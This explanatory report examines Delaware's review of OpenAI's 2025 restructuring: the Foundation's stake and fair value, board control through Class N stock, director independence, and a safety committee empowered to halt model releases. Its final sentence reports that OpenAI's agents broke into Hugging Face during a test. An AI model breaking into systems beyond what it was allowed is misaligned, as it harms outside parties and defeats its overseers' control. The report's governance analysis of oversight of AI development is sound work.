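# Delaware's review of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the conditions it set

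## Why Delaware had a say, and how the review ran

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. On 28 October 2025 it completed a reorganization that moved its business into a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC ("the PBC"). The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation", including when referring to earlier years). It received about a quarter of the PBC's shares and the right to appoint the PBC's directors. Lawyers call this exchange of old ownership interests for new shares a recapitalization.

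Kathy Jennings, Delaware's Attorney General, examined the plan for just over a year and could have challenged it in court. Instead she issued a Statement of No Objection, which lists her conditions for letting the deal proceed. They cover control of the PBC's board, how directors decide safety questions, and what OpenAI must tell the state. A day earlier, Rob Bonta, the Attorney General of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had agreed to a memorandum with largely similar terms.

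### A charity that controlled a business

The Foundation's legal purpose, or "mission", is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders first tried to fund this mission with donations. They raised $130.5 million, according to *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing the restructuring from former OpenAI employees, legal experts and nonprofit groups. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that by 2018 the board saw that the cost of computing power was outgrowing what donors would give.

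In 2019 the Foundation's board set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, that could take investors' money. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything the business made beyond the caps belonged to the Foundation. OpenAI told investors that its duty to the mission came before profit, and that it might never make a profit.

By 2024, according to OpenAI, those terms were making it harder to raise money. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had stayed out of recent rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest did so on the condition that it promptly change its structure. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not make the change within two years.

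OpenAI chose the form of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Delaware law (8 Del. C. § 362(a)) requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) said the form frees directors to favor public goals even when that reduces profits. But it doesn't require them to put the public first, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that only stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for striking the balance badly. Members of the public can't sue on their own behalf, even if they think the company has abandoned its stated benefit.

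### The Attorney General as humanity's representative

A charity has no stockholders to hold its directors accountable, and the people it serves are usually too scattered to sue. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents those beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

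The Attorney General's power over charities comes from judges' decisions. Wright (2026), in *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, a ruling by a magistrate of Delaware's Court of Chancery, described protecting the beneficiaries of Delaware charities as the Attorney General's "long-standing common law responsibility". Private parties have a much harder time establishing standing to sue. In the 1979 case *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the institute conceded that the Attorney General could see to its proper administration but contested a private plaintiff's right to take part. Wright also quotes the rule from *Wier* that donors who have given up all interest in a gift have no standing over its use. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, faced a dispute over standing when he sued to stop the restructuring.

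Wright cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, as authority for the Attorney General's role. The facts of that case somewhat resemble OpenAI's. A family foundation had traded away a large block of stock in a deal with Kirby family members on both sides. The Attorney General challenged the trade as unfair to the charity and asked the court to appoint independent directors and order an investment bank's opinion on the price.

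The court decided that corporate law, rather than the stricter law of trusts, governs a charitable corporation. Trust law nearly forbids self-dealing by trustees, while corporate law lets such a deal stand if disinterested directors approve it or if the directors prove it entirely fair. Judges will not second-guess the wisdom of a decision by a charity's directors if it looks valid on its face. But the directors have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and they have no power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals.

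Jennings could go to court to block the recapitalization, but not merely because she thought it a bad idea. She would have had to persuade a judge that it endangered the Foundation's purpose or gave the Foundation too little for its assets. *Not For Private Gain* relied on this passage of *Oberly* to argue that control over how AGI gets built was so central to the mission that giving it up would exceed the directors' powers. It also argued that because the state supervises charities, passing control to an independent PBC would remove most of the state's power to supervise OpenAI.

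A Statement of No Objection records a prosecutor's decision not to sue, on stated terms. No court approved the deal or ruled that it was lawful. Fortune wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI needed "approval" from both attorneys general, which describes the politics fairly but overstates the legal position. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) uses the word "settlement" in its title, although Jennings had not sued. Bonta described his decision to Fortune in similarly narrow terms, saying that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), he made his position depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him and reserved all his rights.

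### From the first letter to the statement

Reports appeared in September 2024 that OpenAI wanted to free its business from the Foundation's control. Jennings opened her review on 9 October and wrote to OpenAI's lawyers asking to see the terms before any deal closed, so that the charity's assets would not pass into private hands "without due consideration". Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied through Axios that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive "full value for its current stake". Jennings's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state rarely steps in at this level and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals.

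OpenAI published its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the Foundation would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The Foundation would have had no more say over AI development than a minority shareholder has.

Musk, who by then ran the rival company xAI, was already asking a federal court in California to halt the conversion. Jennings sent that court a friend-of-the-court brief, dated 29 December, that did not take Musk's side. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported the brief as the disclosure of an investigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer later wrote that both attorneys general had filed papers challenging the structure, but reporting from the time shows only Jennings's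 brief and no comment from Bonta. Musk's lawyers answered within days. According to Mealey's' *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025), they welcomed the investigation but argued that Delaware had already failed to do its job and could not protect their clients' interests.

The brief may have hurt Musk more than it helped him. Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* quoted Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, who thought a judge would be less willing to block a deal that the responsible state official was already watching. The judge refused to block the deal in March 2025, though she offered a faster trial.

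OpenAI's competitors, along with nonprofit and labor groups, put pressure on the two states. In January Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked them to make OpenAI auction a major stake so that bidders would set a fair price for the charity's assets. In February Musk bid $97.4 billion for the Foundation, an offer OpenAI's lawyers called a sham. Meta, another competitor, urged Bonta to block the conversion. In April a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups petitioned Bonta about the value of the charity's assets, and Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to keep the Foundation in control.

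On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the Foundation would keep control of the new PBC. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's lawyers also cited conversations with them, as well as the board's own deliberation and advice from civic leaders. The announcement also confirmed that the caps on investors' profits would be removed.

The talks continued over the summer and into September. On 5 September Jennings and Bonta also wrote to OpenAI about harm to ChatGPT's users, after a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that had each followed long use of the chatbot. They told the company that it and its industry were "not where they need to be in ensuring safety". Seven weeks later, in the California memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

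OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's memorandum is dated 27 October, and Jennings issued her statement the next morning. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lawyer Toberoff called the result a "hastily arranged deal" that could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct. The last stage was quick, but Jennings had by then been reviewing the restructuring for a year. Musk's suit continued, and MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* reported OpenAI's response that he was trying to take over a job that belonged to the two attorneys general.

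### Whether the Foundation got fair value

Jennings named three aims for her review: the safety mission should come first, undiluted by the PBC's financial interests; the Foundation should keep control of the PBC; and the Foundation should be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. The first two protect the charity's purpose and the third protects its assets, which is roughly how *Oberly* divides a director's special duty. Critics of the deal mostly concede that she made progress on protecting the charity's purpose, but they think she failed on the money.

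Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser to help with the analysis. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that she also hired lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, and that both firms supported Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks with OpenAI.

The Foundation received about 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion at investors' valuation of OpenAI at the time, around $500 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside backer, got about 27%, or $135 billion, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported. Employees and everyone else held the remaining 47% or so, worth roughly $235 billion.

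The Foundation's 26% stake, worth $130 billion, is larger than earlier proposals, but most of the increase in dollar value came from the rise in OpenAI's valuation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites press reports from January 2025 that put the prospective stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which it was then raising money. At the October 2024 valuation, a 26% stake would have been worth $41 billion.

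The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years", as OpenAI described it. Not For Private Gain reads this as a rise at any time within fifteen years, which would be easier to meet. Tenfold growth from October 2025 implies a company worth about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" but has not published the number of shares, so outsiders cannot value the warrant. Not For Private Gain also worried that a reward for fast growth might tempt the Foundation to hurry when it should be careful.

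The harder comparison is with what the Foundation gave up. Its ordinary equity in the old company was small, reportedly about 2% in 2023. The valuable part was its right to everything above the profit caps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Zvi, made the most aggressive case that the Foundation was cheated. Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that investors' capped returns could reach about $272 billion in all. Taking that figure at face value, and ignoring timing, later investors and the Foundation's small ordinary stake, one can work out what the Foundation would collect under each arrangement:

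| Total eventually paid to all owners | Foundation's share, old caps | Foundation's share, 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any warrant shares |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the Foundation at a total of about $368 billion. The Foundation does better with its new shares below that total and much worse above it. If the caps were higher than Levine thought, as Zvi believes, the break-even point rises in proportion.

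Uncertainty strengthens the critics' case. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing. The average payout is still $500 billion and the 26% stake is still worth $130 billion, but the old claim is worth $364 billion on average, because the Foundation would have collected $728 billion, about 73% of the total, in the good outcome. The $234 billion gap is close to the "in excess of $250 billion" that Zvi says the Foundation lost. He also thinks a loss above $500 billion is plausible, but that is harder to support. The old claim would have to be worth more than $630 billion, when investors valued all of OpenAI, including the Foundation's share, at $500 billion. (Zvi first thought that price excluded the Foundation's share, then corrected himself.) A loss that large would require a valuation closer to the $1 trillion that he says OpenAI was seeking for a stock-market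 listing.

Zvi's complaint about Microsoft is weaker. Microsoft said it had held 32.5% of the old company before recent funding rounds. Zvi reasons that if the Foundation then took 26% of the whole company, Microsoft's stake should have shrunk to 24%, but it ended up at 27%. His calculation works only if the 32.5% excluded the Foundation's interest, and Microsoft did not specify in its announcement whether it did.

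In December 2024 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, put the charity's assets at "well north of $30 billion". After OpenAI announced a stake of $100 billion in September 2025, the group argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that even this might be too little. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in under two years, partly because investors expected the caps to disappear. On this view, the charity should get at least the difference between what OpenAI was worth to investors without the caps and what it would have been worth with them. If a capped OpenAI would have fetched less than $370 billion, a $130 billion stake would also be too small. The method is sensible, but it depends on a capped price that nobody observed.

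In response, OpenAI's lawyers argued that a company unable to offer normal shares would lose to better-funded rivals, and that a claim on the distant profits of a failing company is worth little. They also said that the recapitalization was not a sale, because control did not change hands, and that it would give the Foundation money to spend much sooner, potentially making it the best-resourced charity in history. Zvi replies that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps for old ones. He also doubts the refund threat, since investors who had bought in at a valuation under $200 billion would hardly ask for their money back at $500 billion. He seems right about the refunds, but that does not show that new investors would have accepted a company with two classes of owner on such different terms.

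Jennings said her office had worked to ensure fair financial treatment and had used Moelis to "fully analyze" the transaction, but she gave no figure for the Foundation's old claim. According to the California memorandum, Bonta agreed not to object in part because he relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the Foundation. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps it removed. Taylor may have kept his promise of "full value," but the public record lacks the numbers needed to prove it. Based on the numbers that are public, the Foundation gave up most of its claim on the outcomes OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

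Public Citizen also wanted the payment, whatever the valuation, to go to new, independent charities, because it considered the Foundation a rubber stamp for the business. Jennings and Bonta left the shares with the Foundation, and when the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the PBC.

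## Who controls the company's board

The Foundation can choose all of the PBC's directors because it holds a special class of shares, Class N common stock, and only that class carries the right to appoint them. In an ordinary company, the owners of the other 74% of the shares could outvote the Foundation on every board seat.

### How Class N stock works

The Foundation holds the Class N stock, which gives it the right to appoint the PBC's board, and the Foundation's directors choose whom to appoint. The PBC's board hires the chief executive and supervises the business. Investors and employees have no vote on appointments, however many shares they own, so the Foundation keeps this right even when the PBC sells new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks. For example, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a report on how well OpenAI had kept its promises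 to the two states, calculated that the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares.

This is still weaker control than the Foundation had under the old structure, when its board managed the for-profit company and could give it orders on any subject. The Foundation now appoints the company's directors but has little direct say in their decisions outside safety and security.

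The rules for dismissing the chief executive show the difference. In November 2023 the Foundation's board fired Sam Altman by its own vote, though he returned within days. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors must agree to fire him. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) bases this on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk at the trial of his lawsuit. By September 2026 the PBC had eight non-employee directors, so a dismissal needed six votes and any three could block it. A majority of the Foundation's board could get around this by replacing the PBC directors who refused, but that would take two steps and much more resolve.

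The Foundation's control lasts only as long as it keeps the Class N stock. The California Attorney General's memorandum leaves the decision to give up the stock, "if ever", to the Foundation's board, so investors can't take control away. If the directors chose to give it up, they would have to reconcile that choice with their duty to the mission and give the states advance notice of any change of control.

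### Who can remove a director

The Delaware Department of Justice described the Foundation as having the "sole power and authority to appoint" PBC directors, but only "the power to remove" them. The California terms also omit "sole" from the removal power. The omission matters because Article V of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain, which described this rule in November 2025, added that the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

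A two-thirds stockholder vote to remove directors would be hard to win if the Foundation opposed it. When the deal closed, other stockholders held 74% of the shares. Assuming that each share carries one vote and the threshold counts every share, holders of 90% of those shares would have had to support removal. If Microsoft, with its 27%, sided with the Foundation, the remaining 47% could not reach two-thirds even if they voted unanimously.

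A large enough coalition of investors could remove three of the PBC's nine directors in a year, but the Foundation would appoint the replacements. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statements, discussed the rule in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025. He guessed that Microsoft helped negotiate it and thought that it "shouldn't be a headline". His group still objects that investors could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. The objection is fair in principle, but for now a director who angers investors has more to fear from the Foundation's board, which can remove any director by its own vote.

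### What needs the Foundation's written approval

The power to appoint directors would be worth little if those directors could rewrite the company's rules. The PBC therefore needs the Foundation's written approval before it does any of six things. The California memorandum quotes them from the certificate, and Not For Private Gain's paragraph-by-paragraph comparison matches them to paragraph 5 of Delaware's statement:

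- changing the mission in the PBC's certificate
- changing the PBC's corporate governance guidelines
- merging the company or selling its material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating or issuing other stock that can vote on the election of directors
- changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

As an exception to the rule on new voting stock, the PBC may authorize more Class B common stock, or issue it to pay for an acquisition, without the Foundation's approval. Only Class N stock can appoint directors, so any vote Class B holders have on the board presumably concerns removal. If so, a large acquisition paid for in Class B stock would reduce the Foundation's share of the votes on removing a director. Because the approval requirement uses the word "disproportionately", a change that hurt all stockholders equally might not need approval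 either.

The list protects the Foundation's position but does not cover most of the company's conduct. The PBC can borrow money, lobby legislators or sign a contract with the Pentagon without written approval, unless the decision counts as a safety or security matter. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the PBC had taken any of the six listed actions without permission, and the PBC had not amended its certificate. Outsiders have not yet seen the Foundation refuse a request.

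### Which directors are independent

Jennings and Bonta required a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Under the California text, an independent director can't be an employee or a manager, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The PBC's board itself decides whether a director meets the second test. The PBC must also have three committees made up only of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for executive and other pay, and one for nominations and governance. Not For Private Gain could not find public confirmation that these committees exist or of who sits on them.

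The number of directors who pass depends on how strictly one reads the second test. The table shows the Foundation's eleven directors after September 2026 and the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain listed.

| Foundation director | Also a PBC director? | Listed commercial tie |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | Chief executive of OpenAI; invests in its partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
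| Bret Taylor | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
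| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No | Joined after the list appeared |

If only employment disqualifies a director, eight of the PBC's nine directors are independent, since Altman is the only one who works there. If any listed tie disqualifies a director, only three are independent, and the PBC fails the condition, which requires five. Compliance therefore depends on the board having good grounds to consider at least two of Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince independent.

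A customer has a weaker tie to OpenAI than a supplier does, because a bank that buys OpenAI's software can usually buy someone else's. D'Angelo's case also suggests that customers can stand up to the company. He was on the board that fired Altman in 2023, and the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, recalled him voting for it. Ogunlesi's interest is harder to dismiss, because a fund that owns data centers gains when AI companies expand quickly. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing which directors it counts as independent and why.

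Whitmer thought the Attorneys General had probably treated such ties as a routine governance matter, in which directors disclose a conflict and sit out the vote if colleagues ask them to. He considered that approach too weak for OpenAI, but noted that the wording about compromised judgment goes beyond the traditional definition, which gives the states a basis for demanding more.

### Two directors outside the company

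Jennings also required the Foundation to have at least two directors who do not sit on the PBC's board by late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. One of them had to be the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation committee that reviews OpenAI's safety practices. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, already chaired the committee and was one of the two directors from the start. He can attend the PBC's board meetings as an observer.

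OpenAI took most of the year to fill the second place. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, Vélez and Vince, and put both on both boards. Quartz (2026) described the appointments as adding financial executives while OpenAI moved toward a possible share listing. The appointments did not bring OpenAI closer to meeting the condition, and on the strict reading they made the PBC's board less independent. With them, three of nine directors have no listed tie, compared with three of seven without them.

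The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. It presented the appointment as building on its commitments to the two states. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

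The California text calls for "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee chair, to serve only on the board of the Foundation, the nonprofit ("NFP"). Read literally, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano. Delaware's summary doesn't include the word, and Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI from the beginning to fill the seat with a new expert. It would be strange to fault the company on this ground for appointing Christiano.

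Whitmer had said that the choice of this director would test OpenAI's good faith, and by that standard the company did well. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years. He also wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

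### The same people on both sides

Even with Christiano, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim was too sweeping, since Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. But one committee's requests don't show that the full board would use its power over appointments with the same concern for safety.

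Not For Private Gain worried that if most of the shared directors put the PBC first, their power to appoint and remove one another would do nothing for the mission and would mainly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a Financial Times report from February 2025, the month of Musk's bid, that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. A defense against Musk can also protect the mission, so that motive alone is weak evidence that the powers wouldn't serve it.

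The usual reply to concerns about shared directors is that they owe separate duties to each body. When they act for the PBC, they weigh the mission against other interests, except on safety and security, where they consider only the mission. When they act for the Foundation, they owe loyalty and care to the Foundation, its mission and the public. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that large overlaps are common among related companies and could even help, because a director who decided on the Foundation's behalf that the PBC should change course would not have to persuade a separate set of people. He would still have preferred roughly the reverse arrangement, with about two shared directors and the rest on only one board.

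The comparison with other corporate families is less reassuring than it sounds, because a parent company often owns its subsidiary outright and their interests rarely conflict. Outside investors own about three-quarters of the PBC, and they want a return. If the PBC's nine directors negotiate and approve a merger, the Foundation must then decide whether to consent, and the same nine people hold nine of its eleven votes. Their duty requires them to consider a different question in the second vote, but they have already committed themselves to the deal. Kolter and Christiano can't block it alone, and even if the three shared directors without listed ties join them, they have five votes, one short of a majority. The Foundation can therefore stop a deal the PBC's board has approved only if at least one director with a commercial tie to OpenAI or its market votes against it.

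The directors' separate duties can still matter in court. The Attorney General could use the fairness test from *Oberly* to challenge a decision that benefited the PBC but harmed the Foundation, though she would first need to know how the directors reached it.

OpenAI could make the separation more convincing by giving the Foundation its own advisers. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive, and OpenAI had not said whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers. The Attorneys General required annual training for shared directors on their duties to each board. Under the California terms, the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, so the company helps teach directors when to put the Foundation first.

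Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research. He answered that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the Foundation's oversight role. The answer is weak evidence of that because the question was about research staff, but "grantmaking organization" is still an odd way for the chair to describe a charity that controls the company.

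### What a share listing could change

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering (IPO). The company had not decided on timing, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August its finance chief told employees that it would go public in 2027 or sooner.

An IPO would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would keep its Class N stock, and the PBC could not take away that stock's rights without the Foundation's written approval. But banks or large investors might ask for weaker Class N rights in return for supporting the IPO. The Foundation's board would then have to decide whether to agree, and nine of its directors would also be responsible for making the IPO succeed. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and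 the safety committee's contractual rights will survive an IPO.

Issuing new shares would also make it easier for investors to remove directors. On the same assumptions as before, if the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, removing a director would require votes from 78% of the other shares, down from 90% when the PBC was formed. Spreading ownership among small shareholders might offset this, since many of them never vote.

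A public offering could help the mission in some ways. The prospectus would have to name the directors whom the PBC considers independent, which OpenAI has so far left unclear. US stock exchanges normally require an independent majority, but they exempt companies in which one holder controls the election of directors, as the Foundation does. The Attorneys General's condition would then be the main rule requiring an independent majority.

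A listing would also let many more people sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. In a private PBC, stockholders need at least 2% of the shares to bring such a case, or about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In a listed PBC, Delaware law requires only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so a small foundation or a wealthy critic could buy enough stock to sue.

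## Who decides when safety and profit conflict

The Foundation's power to appoint the PBC's directors matters only if those directors must decide some questions differently from other companies' directors. Jennings therefore set conditions on how the directors handle safety and ensured that a Foundation committee could still overrule them.

### One mission and a Charter

The PBC's mission must be the same as the Foundation's mission, which the recapitalization did not change. The full version, which 80,000 Hours quoted from the Foundation's 2020 certificate of incorporation, adds that the corporation "may also" support efforts to develop and distribute AGI safely.

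The word "may" makes safety work look optional. Fortune (2026), which compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings since 2016, reported that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University's Fletcher School told Fortune that because neither organization's mission explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". He slightly overstates the problem, since a technology that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, and the Delaware Department of Justice reads the mission as including "safe development and distribution". OpenAI's website also describes the mission as requiring progress on safety. But such a general aim gives a judge little to measure a decision against, so accountability for safety depends mostly on the more specific conditions.

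The PBC must pursue the mission using the principles in the OpenAI Charter, a short statement OpenAI published in 2018. The Charter covers broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. It also contains an unusual promise, known as "stop and assist", that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI's leaders worried that the last stage of development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

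If a careful rival were one year from AGI and OpenAI were three years away, an ordinary company in OpenAI's position would raise more money and try to catch up. Under the Charter, OpenAI should instead offer to help the rival, even if its own investors lose most of their money. OpenAI's mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, which is a different goal.

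A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". But the Charter's stop-and-assist promise is not in the PBC's certificate, so Not For Private Gain concluded that it doesn't legally bind the company. Jennings could still argue that ignoring the promise broke a condition of her statement. She might find that hard to prove, because the Charter doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help. In September 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, but OpenAI had not explained how it would carry out the promise.

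### The mission-only rule

The PBC's directors usually balance different interests, but on safety and security issues they must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule is in Article III of the PBC's certificate, which the newsletter Obsolete obtained and published. The rule also covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role.

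The rule needs to be in the certificate because Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a corporation's board in charge of its business, except where the law or the corporation's certificate provides otherwise. A certificate can therefore change how directors use their powers, which a press release or an internal policy can't do. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate changed the default. The old company's operating agreement had put the mission first in all decisions. The new certificate does so only for safety and security, which leaves out other areas where profit can easily conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

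It is not certain how a court would treat the rule. An investor might argue that a certificate can't override the balancing that Delaware's PBC statute requires, and the Attorneys General would presumably cite Section 141(a) in response. Tyler Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that there was no reported case of stockholders suing to enforce a PBC's mission, but he thought the rule's clear wording would help a stockholder who tried.

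A hypothetical example shows how much the rule could matter. OpenAI has finished a profitable new model, but its engineers have found a security problem that would take three months to fix. Waiting would cost the company $2 billion in profit. Releasing the model now would carry a 10% chance of an accident that causes $50 billion in damage, of which OpenAI would have to pay $10 billion. The expected damage from releasing it now is therefore $5 billion, including $1 billion that OpenAI would pay.

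| Standard | Cost of waiting that directors count | Cost of releasing that directors count | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | $2 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| Ordinary PBC | $2 billion | Up to $5 billion | Either |
| OpenAI's PBC, on a safety issue | Only harm to the mission | $5 billion | Wait, unless waiting itself harms the mission |

Directors of an ordinary corporation could still choose to wait, for instance to protect the company's reputation, but they would have to connect the choice to stockholders' interests. Directors of an ordinary PBC could justify waiting as a way to avoid harm to outsiders, or could decide that the lost profit mattered more. OpenAI's directors cannot count the $2 billion as a loss to investors.

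Directors could still consider money when it serves the mission, though. A director could argue that OpenAI needs the $2 billion for safety research, or that a delay would let a more careless company take the lead. The rule permits these arguments because they are about the mission, but they favor the same decision a profit-seeking director would make. The Foundation's warrant raises the same difficulty because it rewards fast growth. The rule stops directors from counting a payout from the warrant as a gain to a stockholder, but they might still count it as money for charity.

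Sometimes these arguments will be right. To tell an honest argument from an excuse, the Attorneys General would need to see what the directors wrote down when they decided. Not For Private Gain asked the Attorneys General to require such records for important decisions, including whether to release a model.

### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee became an oversight body of the board in September 2024, and Sam Altman left it around the same time. The Decoder reported then that senior managers would brief the committee on the safety of major new models, and that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". The 2025 terms give the committee this power without mentioning the full board.

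Jennings required the committee to stay with the Foundation. If it belonged to the PBC, it would answer to a board that also has to think about investors. It would also be harder for her to supervise, because an Attorney General has far more authority over a charity than over a business.

The committee can require mitigations, which are changes that make a model safer to use, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It can also require mitigations that those thresholds don't. The thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to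 exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model at this level needs stronger safeguards, but the committee could also hold back a less capable model, or one that had every safeguard on OpenAI's list.

The committee's discretion is especially important while the framework is incomplete. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, and that it listed no safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026, the company said it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime.

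The committee's power is less clear before a model is ready for release. It oversees both "model development and deployment", and Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, guessed that it could also stop training. But the strongest measure Jennings and Bonta named is halting a release. There was no release to halt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

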